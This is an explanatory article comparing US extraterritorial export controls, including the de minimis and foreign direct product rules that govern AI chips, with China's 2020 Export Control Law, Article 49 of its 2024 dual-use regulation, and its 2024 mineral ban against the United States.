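# China's extraterritorial export controls and the US rules they follow

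## How US export controls reach goods made and sold abroad

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or a ban on sending them. Governments use export controls mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from rivals. Many controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, the same advanced computer chip can train a commercial AI model or run a weapons simulation.

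Most export controls apply to what leaves a country's own territory. For decades, the United States has also required licences for some goods that a foreign company makes abroad and sells to a foreign customer, because the goods contain American parts or the factory used American technology. Such controls are called extraterritorial because they bind people or goods outside the territory of the state that made them. Since 2020 China has written similar powers into its own law, and in October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) applied them to foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. China has suspended the October rules until 10 January 2027. Both countries' controls affect AI, whose hardware depends on Taiwanese chip plants, Dutch and Japanese machines, American design software and Chinese minerals. The Chinese rules are hard to understand without knowing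 the American ones, which came first.

### Writing a rule and enforcing it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls on dual-use items and has wide discretion in writing them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, attribute this discretion to a 1949 statute that gave the executive broad authority over what needs a licence and largely exempted its rule-making from public comment. BIS can therefore extend its controls abroad quickly. It announced two new extraterritorial rules within 24 hours of Russian forces crossing into Ukraine in February 2022, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

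A state can make rules for conduct abroad even if it cannot enforce them there, and international law permits some such rules. Under the protective principle, a state may regulate what foreigners do outside its territory when their conduct threatens its security. In *Out of Control*, a law-journal comment on the US rules, Teter (2026) identifies this principle as the US government's legal basis for them. Teter accepts that basis for military goods going to military users but doubts that it covers a laptop going to a commercial buyer.

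Enforcement is harder, because US officials have no police powers in Germany or Taiwan. Under *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the chapter that defines the US rules' reach, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may investigate and check shipments overseas, but its officials should stay within the host country's laws as far as possible. In practice, the US government acts against what it can reach, such as a foreign firm's property in the United States or its supply of American goods. Teter points out that the rules would be hard to enforce against a manufacturer that has no American property and already has all the American equipment it wants.

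### Re-exports

The simplest US rule is that items of US origin stay within BIS's jurisdiction wherever they are. An item is re-exported when it is sent from one foreign country to another after leaving the country that controls it. If a Dutch laboratory buys an American signal analyser and sells it to a Vietnamese company five years later, that sale is a re-export, and the laboratory has to check whether US rules require a licence for Vietnam. It also has to check before passing the analyser to a new user inside the Netherlands, which BIS calls an in-country transfer.

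BIS describes such an item as "subject to the EAR", meaning that it falls under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether the seller also needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer, the intended use and the item's place on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive items. Ordinary goods that are not on the list are labelled EAR99 and can go to most places without a licence.

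### American parts inside a foreign product

Under its de minimis rule, BIS controls a foreign-made product containing American parts only if the product's controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. In the August 2026 text, that threshold is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

For certain items, any amount of American content is enough to bring a foreign product under US control. This applies to products containing most kinds of listed US military or satellite parts if they are going to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also applies to foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled US encryption technology, and to certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, when they are bound for advanced chip production. The lithography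 rule does not apply if the country from which the machine was first exported has put the equipment on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands did in September 2024. This gives allies a reason to adopt matching controls, since doing so exempts their exporters from the zero threshold.

To find the percentage, the exporter divides the value of the controlled US content by the value of the finished product. Controlled content means American parts that would themselves need a licence for the product's destination, so the same machine can have a different percentage for each country. The exporter values the parts at market prices where the factory is, and the product at market prices where it is sold.

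In a hypothetical case, a German company makes a precision measuring machine and sells it in China for €1,000,000. The machine contains an American laser and control electronics worth €180,000, which would need a US licence if they were shipped there separately. It also contains €150,000 of American motors, cables and fittings that would not need a licence.

- **Sale to China:** €180,000 ÷ €1,000,000 = 18%. This is under 25%, so the de minimis rule does not apply. American parts of every kind make up 33% of the price, but the motors and cables do not count.
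- **Sale to China after the market price falls to €700,000:** €180,000 ÷ €700,000 = 25.7%. The machine is now subject to US rules, although the company has not changed a single part.
- **Sale to North Korea at the original price:** the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* count even ordinary EAR99 parts for this destination, so the share is €330,000 ÷ €1,000,000 = 33%, well over the 10% line.

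The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules for calculating the US share of a foreign-made product exclude technology and source code that the manufacturer uses to design or produce it. A machine that German engineers developed using American blueprints and software could therefore have a US share of zero.

### American technology behind a foreign product

The foreign direct product rule controls a foreign-made product because its maker used US technology, software or equipment, regardless of what the product contains. The product may be the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or it may be made by a plant that is itself the direct product of US technology, or by a "major component" of such a plant. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including, according to BIS, testing equipment.

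The rule dates from 1959 and was narrow for sixty years. According to Teter, it applied only when the finished product was itself sensitive, the technology behind it was controlled US technology, and the product was going to particular countries. The national security rule, the version that survives from this period, also requires that the technology be of a kind that Americans may export only with a written assurance from the recipient. Law firm Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* calls the structure of this condition a holdover from the Cold War.

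The German exporter passed the de minimis test at 18%, but it must also apply this second test. Suppose its engineers developed the measuring machine from US technology that they received in return for such an assurance. If the machine is on the Commerce Control List for national security reasons, a sale to China would be subject to US rules even if the machine contained no American parts. If the machine is not on the list, the national security rule does not apply, and the company can normally ship it without US permission, though that also depends on who the buyer is.

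### The Entity List and the Huawei rule

The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS adds companies, institutes and individuals that it judges a threat to US national security or foreign policy. An ordinary listing restricts only goods that are already subject to US jurisdiction. It also does not change the de minimis calculation, because BIS tells exporters to ignore Entity List restrictions when they decide which parts count as controlled. The German company could therefore sell its unlisted machine, at 18%, to an ordinary Entity List company in China.

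Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, was on the Entity List, but it designed its own chips and had them made in Taiwan, outside the reach of the listing. In May 2020 BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule for Huawei, attached to the Entity List as "footnote 1". The first version covered chips that foreign plants made to Huawei's own designs with American technology or tools, so Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. In August BIS dropped the design condition. According to Nagpal's *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)*, it also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list.

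The August version removed the rule's oldest limit, the requirement that the finished product be sensitive. The rule now covers any product made with specified American electronics, computing or telecoms technology, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with it, if the seller knows that a footnote 1 company is a party to the deal or will use the product in its own equipment. The German exporter could need an American licence to send its measuring machine to Huawei just because one electronic tester at the end of the production line was built with that technology.

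Teter objects that such a rule covers sedans, games consoles and robot vacuum cleaners, which nobody regards as security threats, and that BIS could list any product it did consider dangerous. The regulations do cover such goods when the buyer has footnote 1 or footnote 4, a similar mark that BIS created in 2022. Teter makes the same complaint about footnote 5, which BIS attaches to certain companies connected with chip production, but that rule covers only specified types of chipmaking equipment. The extended rules don't apply to companies on the Entity List without any of these footnotes. The case for covering every product is that BIS wants to deny a particular company its inputs, many of which are ordinary goods. That case is stronger for one company than for the more than 150 Huawei entities and nearly 100 AI-related ones that Teter counts.

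### Why the rule covers chips made in Taiwan

The Huawei rule depended on the buyer's name, and a government that wants to keep a whole country from obtaining a class of chips cannot list every possible buyer. On 7 October 2022 BIS turned to the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* put licence requirements on advanced computing chips, on computers that contain them and on some of the equipment for making chips. It came with new foreign direct product rules, so that the requirements would also apply to production outside the United States. The main versions now in the regulations differ in what they cover and for whom:

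| Rule | Foreign-made product | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|
| National security (from 1959) | Items on the control list for national security reasons | China and other listed countries |
| Footnote 1 (2020) | Any product | Huawei and others with this footnote |
| Footnote 4 (2022) | Any product | Mainly Chinese advanced computing entities with this footnote |
| Advanced computing (2022) | Advanced chips and computers containing them | Worldwide since 2025; at first China |
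| Supercomputer (2022) | Any product | Use in a supercomputer in China or Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment (2024) | Specified machines | China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries |

A Chinese company might design an AI chip in Shanghai and order it from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. TSMC's plants, like other leading-edge plants, rely on machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. These machines are essential to production and are direct products of US technology. If the chip is powerful enough to meet the criteria on the control list, it is therefore subject to US rules as soon as it is made, and TSMC needs an American licence to send it to China. The licence is required even if the chip contains no American parts, which makes its de minimis share zero, and even though shipping it to China is not a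 re-export of an American item, since the chip has never been in the United States.

The foreign direct product rule also covers Nvidia's chips, and more directly. Nvidia designs them in California and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they are products of American technology as well as American machines. The rule became the main US instrument over AI hardware because the most advanced AI chips are mostly made outside the United States, where the older controls, which apply to American goods or goods with American parts, can miss them. It lets Washington control both China's purchases of American-designed chips and its orders for Chinese-designed ones. The rule works because American chipmaking tools are a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that one state controls and others cannot quickly replace. It would not cover chips made without American tools, technology or software.

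The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later extended the rule. Since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even for its data centres in other countries, as law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to machines that make chips. A specified Dutch or Japanese machine can be covered just because it contains a chip from a plant with American tools, although BIS excludes some shipments from the licence requirement. Since nearly every modern machine contains chips, and most chip plants have American tools, a foreign equipment maker can do little to avoid the rule by redesigning its machines.

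In January 2025 BIS extended the advanced computing rule worldwide as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger scheme for licensing chips globally. The scheme also treated some AI models as foreign direct products, so a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) would have come under US control if a foreign data centre had produced them on controlled chips. BIS never enforced the scheme, and formally repealed it in November 2026 in the same rule that restricted remote access to AI chips. It kept the chip rule's worldwide scope, however, as law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. An advanced chip shipped from Taiwan to France is therefore subject to US regulation, though the seller needs a licence only for certain destinations and buyers.

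The US can tighten or loosen restrictions on a good by changing its licensing policy, without changing whether the good falls under its jurisdiction. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, and introduced case-by-case review. The chips stayed under US control, but licence applications became more likely to succeed.

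Companies often find it hard to know which chips and customers the rules cover. The newer rules generally apply when a seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden destination or buyer, but a chip plant may not know where a customer's product will end up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offers a model certificate that suppliers can use to warn later buyers that an item may fall under the foreign direct product rules. Using it is voluntary and does not excuse anyone from making their own checks. A stricter rule, from January 2025, covers advanced logic chips. It requires chip plants, including those in Taiwan, and packaging companies to presume that such a chip is restricted unless they can overcome the presumption in a specified way, such as by showing that the designer has BIS approval (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

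### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

When restrictions apply only to named buyers, a listed company can avoid them by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS responded in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Teter estimates that the rule added tens of thousands of companies.

The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies and applies at each level of a chain of ownership. If one listed company owns 30% of a manufacturer and another owns 20%, the manufacturer is restricted. If a listed company owns half of a second firm, and that firm owns half of a third, the third is restricted too, although the listed company's indirect stake in it is only 25%. The foreign direct product rules extend to owned companies in the same way. If a listed company with footnote 1 holds 5% of a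 manufacturer and a listed company without a footnote holds 45%, their combined stake is 50%, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's text applies the Huawei rule to the manufacturer because of the 5% holder's footnote.

Teter argues that a fixed percentage is a poor guide to the risk that goods will be passed on. The rule would cover a firm half owned by British investors and half by fifty listed companies with 1% each, none of which controls it. It would not cover a firm in which one listed company holds 49% and thousands of small shareholders hold the rest, though the listed company could well control it. Both examples are sound, but an exporter can check a percentage against ownership records, at least where good records exist, and would find it much harder to judge who really controls a customer.

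The Affiliates Rule was in force only from 29 September to 9 November 2025, according to *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then suspended the rule for a year as part of a deal with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

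## The 2020 Export Control Law and the 2024 dual-use regulation

China's powers over goods abroad rest on two texts. The Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, is the country's first comprehensive export control statute. The Regulation on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items (the 2024 Regulation), in force since 1 December 2024, supplies much of the detail, and its Article 49 covers foreign-made goods. MOFCOM first proposed a rule on foreign-made goods in 2017, but the draft that went to the legislature in 2019 left it out. The State Council, China's cabinet, brought it back in a different form in 2024.

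### The rules before 2020

From the 1990s, the Chinese government issued separate regulations for nuclear goods, missiles, chemicals, biological agents and arms. Köstner and Nonn (2021), in *The 2020 Chinese export control law*, consider these regulations fairly complete, with the main gap being dual-use goods for conventional weapons. MOFCOM could also impose temporary controls on unlisted items, as it and other agencies did for certain drones in 2015. The regulations mostly served to meet China's international commitments against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Svetlicinii and Wen (2026), in *China's Export Control of Dual Use Items*, write that China moved away from this approach as geopolitical tensions rose and economic restrictions multiplied.

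The old rules had little effect abroad. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2020), they generally did not cover re-exports by foreigners. However, foreign buyers of missile, nuclear and certain chemical and biological goods had to promise not to pass them on without the Chinese government's approval. If they broke the promise, the government could suspend or cancel the export licence.

Customs fines were light. Customs usually applied rules that capped them at 30% of the goods' value, and in the cases that Gibson Dunn found, they ranged from 1% to 18%. The largest fine was 284,000 yuan, about $40,000. Criminal courts could impose much heavier penalties, and one offender received 13 years in prison.

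The law firm Covington's *China Releases Draft Export Control Law for Public Comment* (2017) summarises MOFCOM's three reasons for replacing the patchwork of regulations with a statute: the regulations had weak legal authority, the newest dated from 2007, and the system could not support enforcement in practice. MOFCOM's draft also contained a rule on foreign products, although none of these reasons required one.

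### The re-export clause of 2017

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began drafting the law in 2016 on the State Council's instructions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *China's First Export Control Statute May Be Around the Corner*. In June 2017 MOFCOM published a draft for comment (Ministry of Commerce, 2017). Article 64 applied the law to the re-export of controlled items from one foreign country to another, and to shipments between foreign countries of foreign products in which Chinese controlled items made up a certain share of the value. The value threshold was a de minimis rule on the American model, but the draft left the State Council or the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, to set the percentage later. Article 9 also allowed China to take "corresponding measures" against any country whose export controls discriminated against it.

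Fourteen industry associations objected to re-export controls in the *Joint Comments by Industrial Associations of the United States, Europe and Japan* (2018) from CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls. They argued that such controls have extraterritorial effects, are not part of the international agreements on export controls, and are unnecessary where the importing country already has effective controls. They also warned that the controls would harm China's interests, because companies would struggle to work out whether a product from a long supply chain counted as Chinese, and many would buy parts elsewhere to avoid the trouble. The same argument applies to the American rules, which give foreign manufacturers a reason to design products without American parts.

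The associations also noticed that MOFCOM's explanation of the draft mentioned protecting "important strategic rare materials". China had earlier lost a World Trade Organization case over its limits on exports of rare earths and other materials, and the associations feared that it would use the new law to justify similar limits on security grounds. CISTEC raised the issue again in February 2020, after Chinese state newspapers had threatened to use rare earths against the United States, and concluded that controls on rare earths were likely.

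The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, took up the bill in December 2019. It held further readings in June and October 2020 and adopted the law on 17 October, according to the legislative tracker NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. The December 2019 draft had 48 articles, compared with 70 in MOFCOM's draft. It dropped Article 64, leaving only the undefined word "re-export" in Article 45's list of activities. It also dropped the clause on discriminatory controls and raised the fines for small cases of unlicensed export tenfold, to between 500,000 and 5 million yuan, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *China makes key changes to Draft Export Control Law and seeks comments* (2020).

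Gibson Dunn found the reasons for dropping the re-export definition unclear. Global Law Office, a Chinese firm, thought the drafters might have listened to foreign industry. It praised the deletion as rational and pragmatic because the rule would have reduced Chinese exporters' sales and been hard to administer. Its comments appear in CISTEC's commentary on the draft, *中国輸出管理法草案（改訂草案）についての解説* (2020). Hogan Lovells read the removal of the other clause as an attempt to lower tensions with the United States, since the two governments had just announced their "Phase One" trade deal. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) welcomed the removal.

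Later events suggest that the drafters were postponing these powers more than giving them up. The clause on other countries' export controls came back in the final text of October 2020, and the rule on foreign products in 2024. When the Standing Committee announced its legislative plan for 2020, it also said that the law should have extraterritorial effect, according to *China's New Export Control Law* (Zhao, Kang and Yin 2020), a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda. Köstner and Nonn write that China's legislature often keeps a statute deliberately vague and leaves officials to fill in the details later.

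### What the law requires of people abroad

Seven of the law's 49 articles concern conduct outside China. The official English translation appears in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020).

Article 2 covers Chinese people and companies wherever they are. It defines export control to include restrictions on shipments out of China and on the "provision" of controlled items by Chinese citizens or organisations to foreigners, with no mention of where this happens. A Chinese engineer in Munich who gives a controlled design file to a German colleague could therefore need a licence. *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, from the Canadian government's Trade Commissioner Service, interprets the article the same way. The similar US concept of a "deemed export" covers only technology and source code, while the Chinese version also covers goods and services, as Zhao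 and colleagues point out.

Köstner and Nonn read Article 2 as covering only companies registered in China, so a German company with a Chinese owner would fall outside it. The article could still cover ordinary exchanges between colleagues in a multinational company. It is the least contentious of the seven provisions, though, because international law generally allows a state to regulate its own citizens abroad.

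The law binds foreign buyers through an undertaking by the end user. An exporter must submit a certificate, from the end user or its government, showing who will use the item and for what. Under Article 16, the end user must undertake not to change that use or pass the item to anyone else without the Chinese authorities' consent. An importer that discovers a possible change must report it immediately. A Dutch laboratory that bought a controlled Chinese instrument on these terms would need consent before selling it to a Vietnamese company. The undertaking binds the end user who gave it, and Article 16 does not mention later owners, whereas American control follows the item.

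Article 17 requires the authorities to assess and inspect end users. Zhao and colleagues think this can include visits abroad, but only under agreements with the countries concerned. The 2024 Regulation gives MOFCOM a way to press foreign companies without such an agreement. If an importer or end user doesn't cooperate with a check or send documents on time, MOFCOM may put it on a watchlist. Chinese suppliers can then sell to it only under single-use licences, with a risk assessment for each application and no deadline for MOFCOM's decision.

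The 2024 Regulation also bars Chinese companies from accepting a foreign government's export control inspection without MOFCOM's consent. In serious cases, violators face fines of up to 3 million yuan. American officials who want to check whether a Chinese buyer still has its American equipment therefore need Beijing's permission.

Article 18 creates a restricted list of foreign importers and end users, similar to the US Entity List. The authorities may list a company for breaking its end-use promises, for using controlled items for terrorism, or because it "may endanger national security or interest". Chinese exporters may not trade with listed companies without special permission. Köstner and Nonn could not tell whether this barred all trade or only trade in controlled items. The 2024 Regulation resolved this for dual-use exports by limiting the ban to "the relevant dual-use items". It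 also widened the grounds for listing by letting MOFCOM add a company that endangers national security and that other Chinese departments have already barred from certain dealings.

Under Article 44, a person or organisation outside China that breaks the law's export control provisions, and so endangers China's national security and interests or obstructs its international obligations, "shall be held legally liable". The legislature added this article in the draft of mid-2020, which Covington's *China’s Draft Export Control Law Submitted for Second Review* (2020) described as applying extraterritorially. The harm to security is a condition, so a technical breach should not be enough. But the law also adopts the Chinese leadership's "holistic view of national security", which according to CISTEC spans eleven fields, including the economy, culture and natural resources, so almost any serious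 breach could meet the test. The article contains no penalties of its own, and USCBC complained that the draft did not explain how China would enforce it overseas.

Article 45 applies the law's "relevant provisions" to transit, transshipment, through shipment and re-export of controlled items, and to exports from bonded zones, where goods stay under customs supervision. Most of these activities involve goods that are physically in China, including foreign goods on their way to another country. Re-export is the exception, and the law does not define it or specify which provisions apply to it.

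Article 48 allows China to take countermeasures against a country that abuses export controls in a way that endangers China's security or interests. Zhao and colleagues regard this as stronger than the 2017 clause because the Chinese text now refers to "reciprocal" measures. The government already had such a power in practice, since the Foreign Trade Law, as CISTEC had pointed out, allowed China to respond to discriminatory trade restrictions. When the clause was dropped from the 2019 draft, Bermingham's *Trade war clues sought in China’s ‘ambiguous’ new export control law* reported a widespread view that MOFCOM could still retaliate.

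### The disagreement over foreign-made products

Most lawyers agreed in 2020 that the law had some effect abroad. The German firm Gleiss Lutz, for example, called it "extraterritorial in reach". They disagreed about whether, like the American rules, it covered foreign-made products with Chinese parts. Article 44 could not settle this because it punishes foreigners for breaking duties that other articles create, so the answer depended on the word "re-export" in Article 45.

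Global Law Office thought the 2019 draft probably no longer covered foreign-made products, although the implementing rules would have to confirm this. King & Wood Mallesons, another large Chinese firm, expected the opposite. It considered re-export too basic a concept to leave out and predicted that the government would define it in the implementing rules, perhaps more broadly than in 2017.

CISTEC believed that the draft already covered foreign products with Chinese content. The drafters had kept the Chinese word for re-export from the 2017 text instead of using the ordinary word for transshipment. A separate article already barred end users from transferring items to third parties, so in CISTEC's view "re-export" had to mean something more. But that article binds only end users, not distributors that buy Chinese goods for resale. "Re-export" could therefore cover distributors' sales of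 Chinese-made goods without covering foreign-made products.

Köstner and Nonn went furthest, reasoning that because the final law contains no minimum percentage, companies have to assume that it applies to a foreign product with even a tiny controlled Chinese component. They made an exception for products that have only civilian uses and from which nobody could recover the controlled parts. Global Law Office thought the deletion of Article 64 removed the rule on foreign products, while Köstner and Nonn thought it removed only the limit on that rule. Global Law Office's reading fits the text better, because Article 45 refers to the re-export of "controlled items", and a German machine with a controlled part inside is not obviously a controlled item itself. But Köstner and Nonn were writing for companies facing heavy fines, for which their reading was safer.

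It was unclear whether the law covered even the re-export of Chinese-made goods. Gibson Dunn could not say whether it would apply to an American company that sent a controlled Chinese item on to Mexico. MOFCOM answered this in a video on its export control website, launched in December 2021. The video explained re-export much as BIS does, as the onward shipment of controlled items between foreign countries. The video did not mention foreign-made products, and MOFCOM's 2022 draft of the implementing regulation did not define re-export.

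Ten Japanese organisations asked for clarity in CISTEC's *Joint Comments on the “Draft Export Control Regulations for Dual-Use Items”* (2022). They found it "difficult to conceive" that China would copy the American system. Chinese officials had long condemned US laws applied abroad as "long-arm jurisdiction", and in January 2021 MOFCOM had issued rules to counter such laws. A little over two years after the joint comments, the State Council adopted a regulation that included a power over foreign-made products.

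### Article 49 of the 2024 Regulation

The State Council issued the 2024 Regulation on 30 September 2024. It replaced the separate rules on nuclear dual-use items, missiles, biological items and certain chemicals. Under Article 49, MOFCOM may require people and organisations outside China to comply with the Regulation when they transfer certain items to specific foreign destinations or recipients. A translator's note in *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), an English translation by Georgetown University's CSET, explains that the Chinese word for "outside" covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so a trading company in Hong Kong counts as foreign for this purpose.

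The article covers three categories of item. The examples here are hypothetical:

| Category in Article 49 | Example | Nearest US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Specific dual-use items of Chinese origin | A Dubai trader resells a Chinese-made drone engine | Re-export control |
| Foreign-made dual-use items that contain, incorporate or are mixed with specific Chinese dual-use items | A German company sells a navigation device containing Chinese magnets | De minimis rule |
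| Foreign-made dual-use items produced with specific Chinese technologies or other dual-use items | A Malaysian plant sells magnets made by a Chinese process | Foreign direct product rule |

*China's new export control regulations*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, calls Article 49 China's version of the de minimis and foreign direct product rules. The comparison is fair, but among other differences, Article 49 sets no percentage. In the German example, the magnets might be worth €50 in a device that costs €100,000, or 0.05% of its value. Under the US de minimis rule, a share that small would almost always put the device outside US control. Under Article 49, the device's status depends entirely on whether MOFCOM sets a threshold, and at what level.

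The Chinese power is narrower in another respect, because in both categories of foreign-made goods the finished product must itself be a dual-use item. An ordinary washing machine should not qualify, whatever magnets its motor contains, whereas the American rule for Huawei covers any product made with the specified technology or equipment. But this limit depends on the definition of dual-use items, which under the Regulation includes anything with civilian uses that also helps to increase military potential.

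The category for Chinese technology also includes products made with "other dual-use items" from China. This phrase could cover production equipment and perhaps materials used up in production. The US rule has detailed tests for which plants and equipment count, but Article 49 leaves MOFCOM to set such tests.

The largest difference from the American de minimis rule, which applies all the time, is that Article 49 imposes no duty on foreign companies until MOFCOM issues an announcement specifying the items and the destinations or recipients. Under the article, MOFCOM "may require" foreign operators to comply, and it first did so in December 2024. The Chinese approach spares companies routine calculations, but they cannot know in advance which of their products MOFCOM will choose.

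Whether Article 49 follows from the 2020 law depends on the earlier disagreement about re-export. The State Council went beyond the statute if the legislature left out Article 64 to exclude foreign-made products, but it only filled in a definition if "re-export" always included them. Yang and Tong take the second view in *CHINA*, describing control of Chinese-origin items and control of foreign-made items as two forms of the re-export control mentioned in the law. Their firm, Global Law Office, thought in 2020 that foreign-made products had probably been dropped from the law.

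### Whether MOFCOM must name a target

Article 49 applies to transfers to "specific countries, regions, organizations, or individuals". On a narrow reading, MOFCOM can control transfers only to destinations and persons it has named. It could restrict foreign sales of an item to the United States or to a particular arms manufacturer, but it could not require a licence for sales to all destinations.

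The wording of Article 13, on export bans, supports this reading. It allows MOFCOM, with higher approval, to ban exports of an item altogether or only to "specific countries and regions or specific organizations and individuals". The drafters therefore knew how to provide for both general and targeted measures, but in Article 49 they provided only for targeted ones.

The opposing view is that "specific" just means "specified", so MOFCOM could specify every country, or a whole class of recipients such as military users. MOFCOM might also rely on Article 48 of the Regulation, which covers re-export without limiting destinations and lets MOFCOM write detailed measures together with Customs. But Article 48 does not mention foreign-made products, so it is a better basis for controlling Chinese-made goods. The text better supports the narrow reading, but it is less certain how much that reading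 would help a foreign company in practice, since MOFCOM both writes the announcements and enforces them.

### How licensing works

An exporter must first decide whether its product is a dual-use item, and may ask MOFCOM if it cannot tell. It needs a licence for any item on the control list or under temporary control. It also needs one for an unlisted item if it knows, should know or has heard from the authorities that the item may endanger national security or interests, or contribute to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Köstner and Nonn note that the earlier catch-all rule for dual-use items covered only weapons of mass destruction.

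The 2024 Regulation provides for three kinds of permission:

- **A single-item licence** allows one export of a specific item to one end user and lasts up to a year.
- **A general licence** allows repeated exports to one or more end users for up to three years. Applicants need a working compliance system, an export record and fairly stable customers.
- **An export certificate** requires only registration before each shipment. It covers low-risk cases such as returning repaired goods, bringing exhibits home and sending out spare parts for civilian aircraft.

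An applicant for a single-item licence submits identity documents, the contract, a technical description or test report, and documents about the end user and end use. A foreign company that applies under Article 49 might therefore have to tell the Chinese government who its customers are and how its product works.

MOFCOM has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide after it accepts an application. The 2017 draft contained the same limit, but the legislature replaced it with an unspecified "statutory time period", and the 2024 Regulation restored it. The exceptions are wide:

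- If an export would significantly affect national security or interests, MOFCOM must seek approval from the State Council, and sometimes also from the Central Military Commission. The deadline then does not apply.
- Time that MOFCOM spends on technical identification, expert opinions or on-site checks does not count towards the 45 days.
- There is no deadline if the buyer is on the watchlist.

These exceptions matter most for the goods that foreign buyers would find hardest to replace, because those exports are the most likely to count as significant for national interests. A rejected applicant can ask for an administrative review, but its result is final. MOFCOM can also suspend a licence if the security situation, the end user or another relevant factor changes significantly. In September 2025, MOFCOM published a draft of more detailed licensing measures to replace a text from 2005, according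 to Mondaq's *China strengthens export controls and proposes new licensing rules*.

### Fines and other penalties

The law bases most fines on the revenue from the illegal transaction, and sets a fixed range for smaller cases:

| Violation | Usual fine | Fine in smaller cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting without a licence or beyond its terms | 5–10 times revenue | 500,000–5 million yuan if revenue is below 500,000 |
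| Obtaining a licence by fraud or bribery | 5–10 times revenue | 200,000–2 million yuan if revenue is below 200,000 |
| Trading with a company on the restricted list | 10–20 times revenue | 500,000–5 million yuan if revenue is below 500,000 |
| Knowingly providing freight, finance or other services for an illegal export | 3–5 times revenue | 100,000–500,000 yuan if revenue is below 100,000 |

A company that exported controlled goods worth 2 million yuan without a licence would face a fine of 10 to 20 million yuan ($1.5 million to $2.9 million) and lose its illegal gains. Under the customs rules that officials usually applied before 2020, its maximum fine would have been 600,000 yuan. Even for a shipment worth 1,000 yuan, the minimum fine is now 500,000 yuan. The authorities may also refuse a violator's licence applications for five years and ban the responsible managers from the export business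 for the same period, or for life after a criminal conviction. Zhao and colleagues add that unlicensed export can amount to the crime of smuggling.

The lawmakers wrote these penalties mainly for exporters in China, and it is unclear how they apply to a foreign company that breaks a rule under Article 49. MOFCOM could argue that a foreign operator becomes an exporter, subject to the fines for unlicensed export, when MOFCOM requires it to comply with the Regulation. The Regulation also punishes anyone who helps exporters, importers or end users evade the controls, and does not limit this to people in China. But its fines for breaking promises to MOFCOM apply only to domestic importers and end users. For foreign ones, it provides the watchlist and the restricted list, which MOFCOM can use to cut off their Chinese supplies without having to collect fines abroad.

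## Bans that follow Chinese goods through third countries: the United States in 2024, Japan in 2026

MOFCOM first used its power over goods abroad on 3 December 2024, two days after the 2024 Regulation took effect. It was responding to BIS, which had added 136 Chinese entities to the Entity List the day before. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 46 restricted exports of dual-use items to the United States and threatened people in any country who passed such items on to Americans. In January 2026, in a dispute over Taiwan, MOFCOM issued a similar ban against Japan, which also covers Chinese goods after they have left China.

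### Announcement No. 46

In the English text of CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), the announcement has two clauses and a final sentence:

- **Clause 1** prohibits exports of dual-use items to US military users or for military uses.
- **Clause 2** stops exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", even for civilian use. For graphite, it only requires stricter checks on who will use the material and for what.
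- **The final sentence** makes any organisation or individual, from any country, legally responsible for passing "relevant dual-use items" of Chinese origin to a US organisation or individual in violation of the two clauses.

Gallium and germanium go into chips and telecoms equipment, and antimony goes into flame retardants, batteries and ammunition. Superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, cut and grind other hard materials. Exporters already needed licences for the three metals, but under clause 2, applications that had been decided case by case would almost certainly be refused.

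China has a much stronger hold on gallium than on antimony mining. It accounts for 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to the US Geological Survey's summary *Gallium* (2026). In *Antimony* (2026), another of the survey's summaries, Klochko estimates that Chinese mines produced 40,000 of the world's 110,000 tonnes in 2025.

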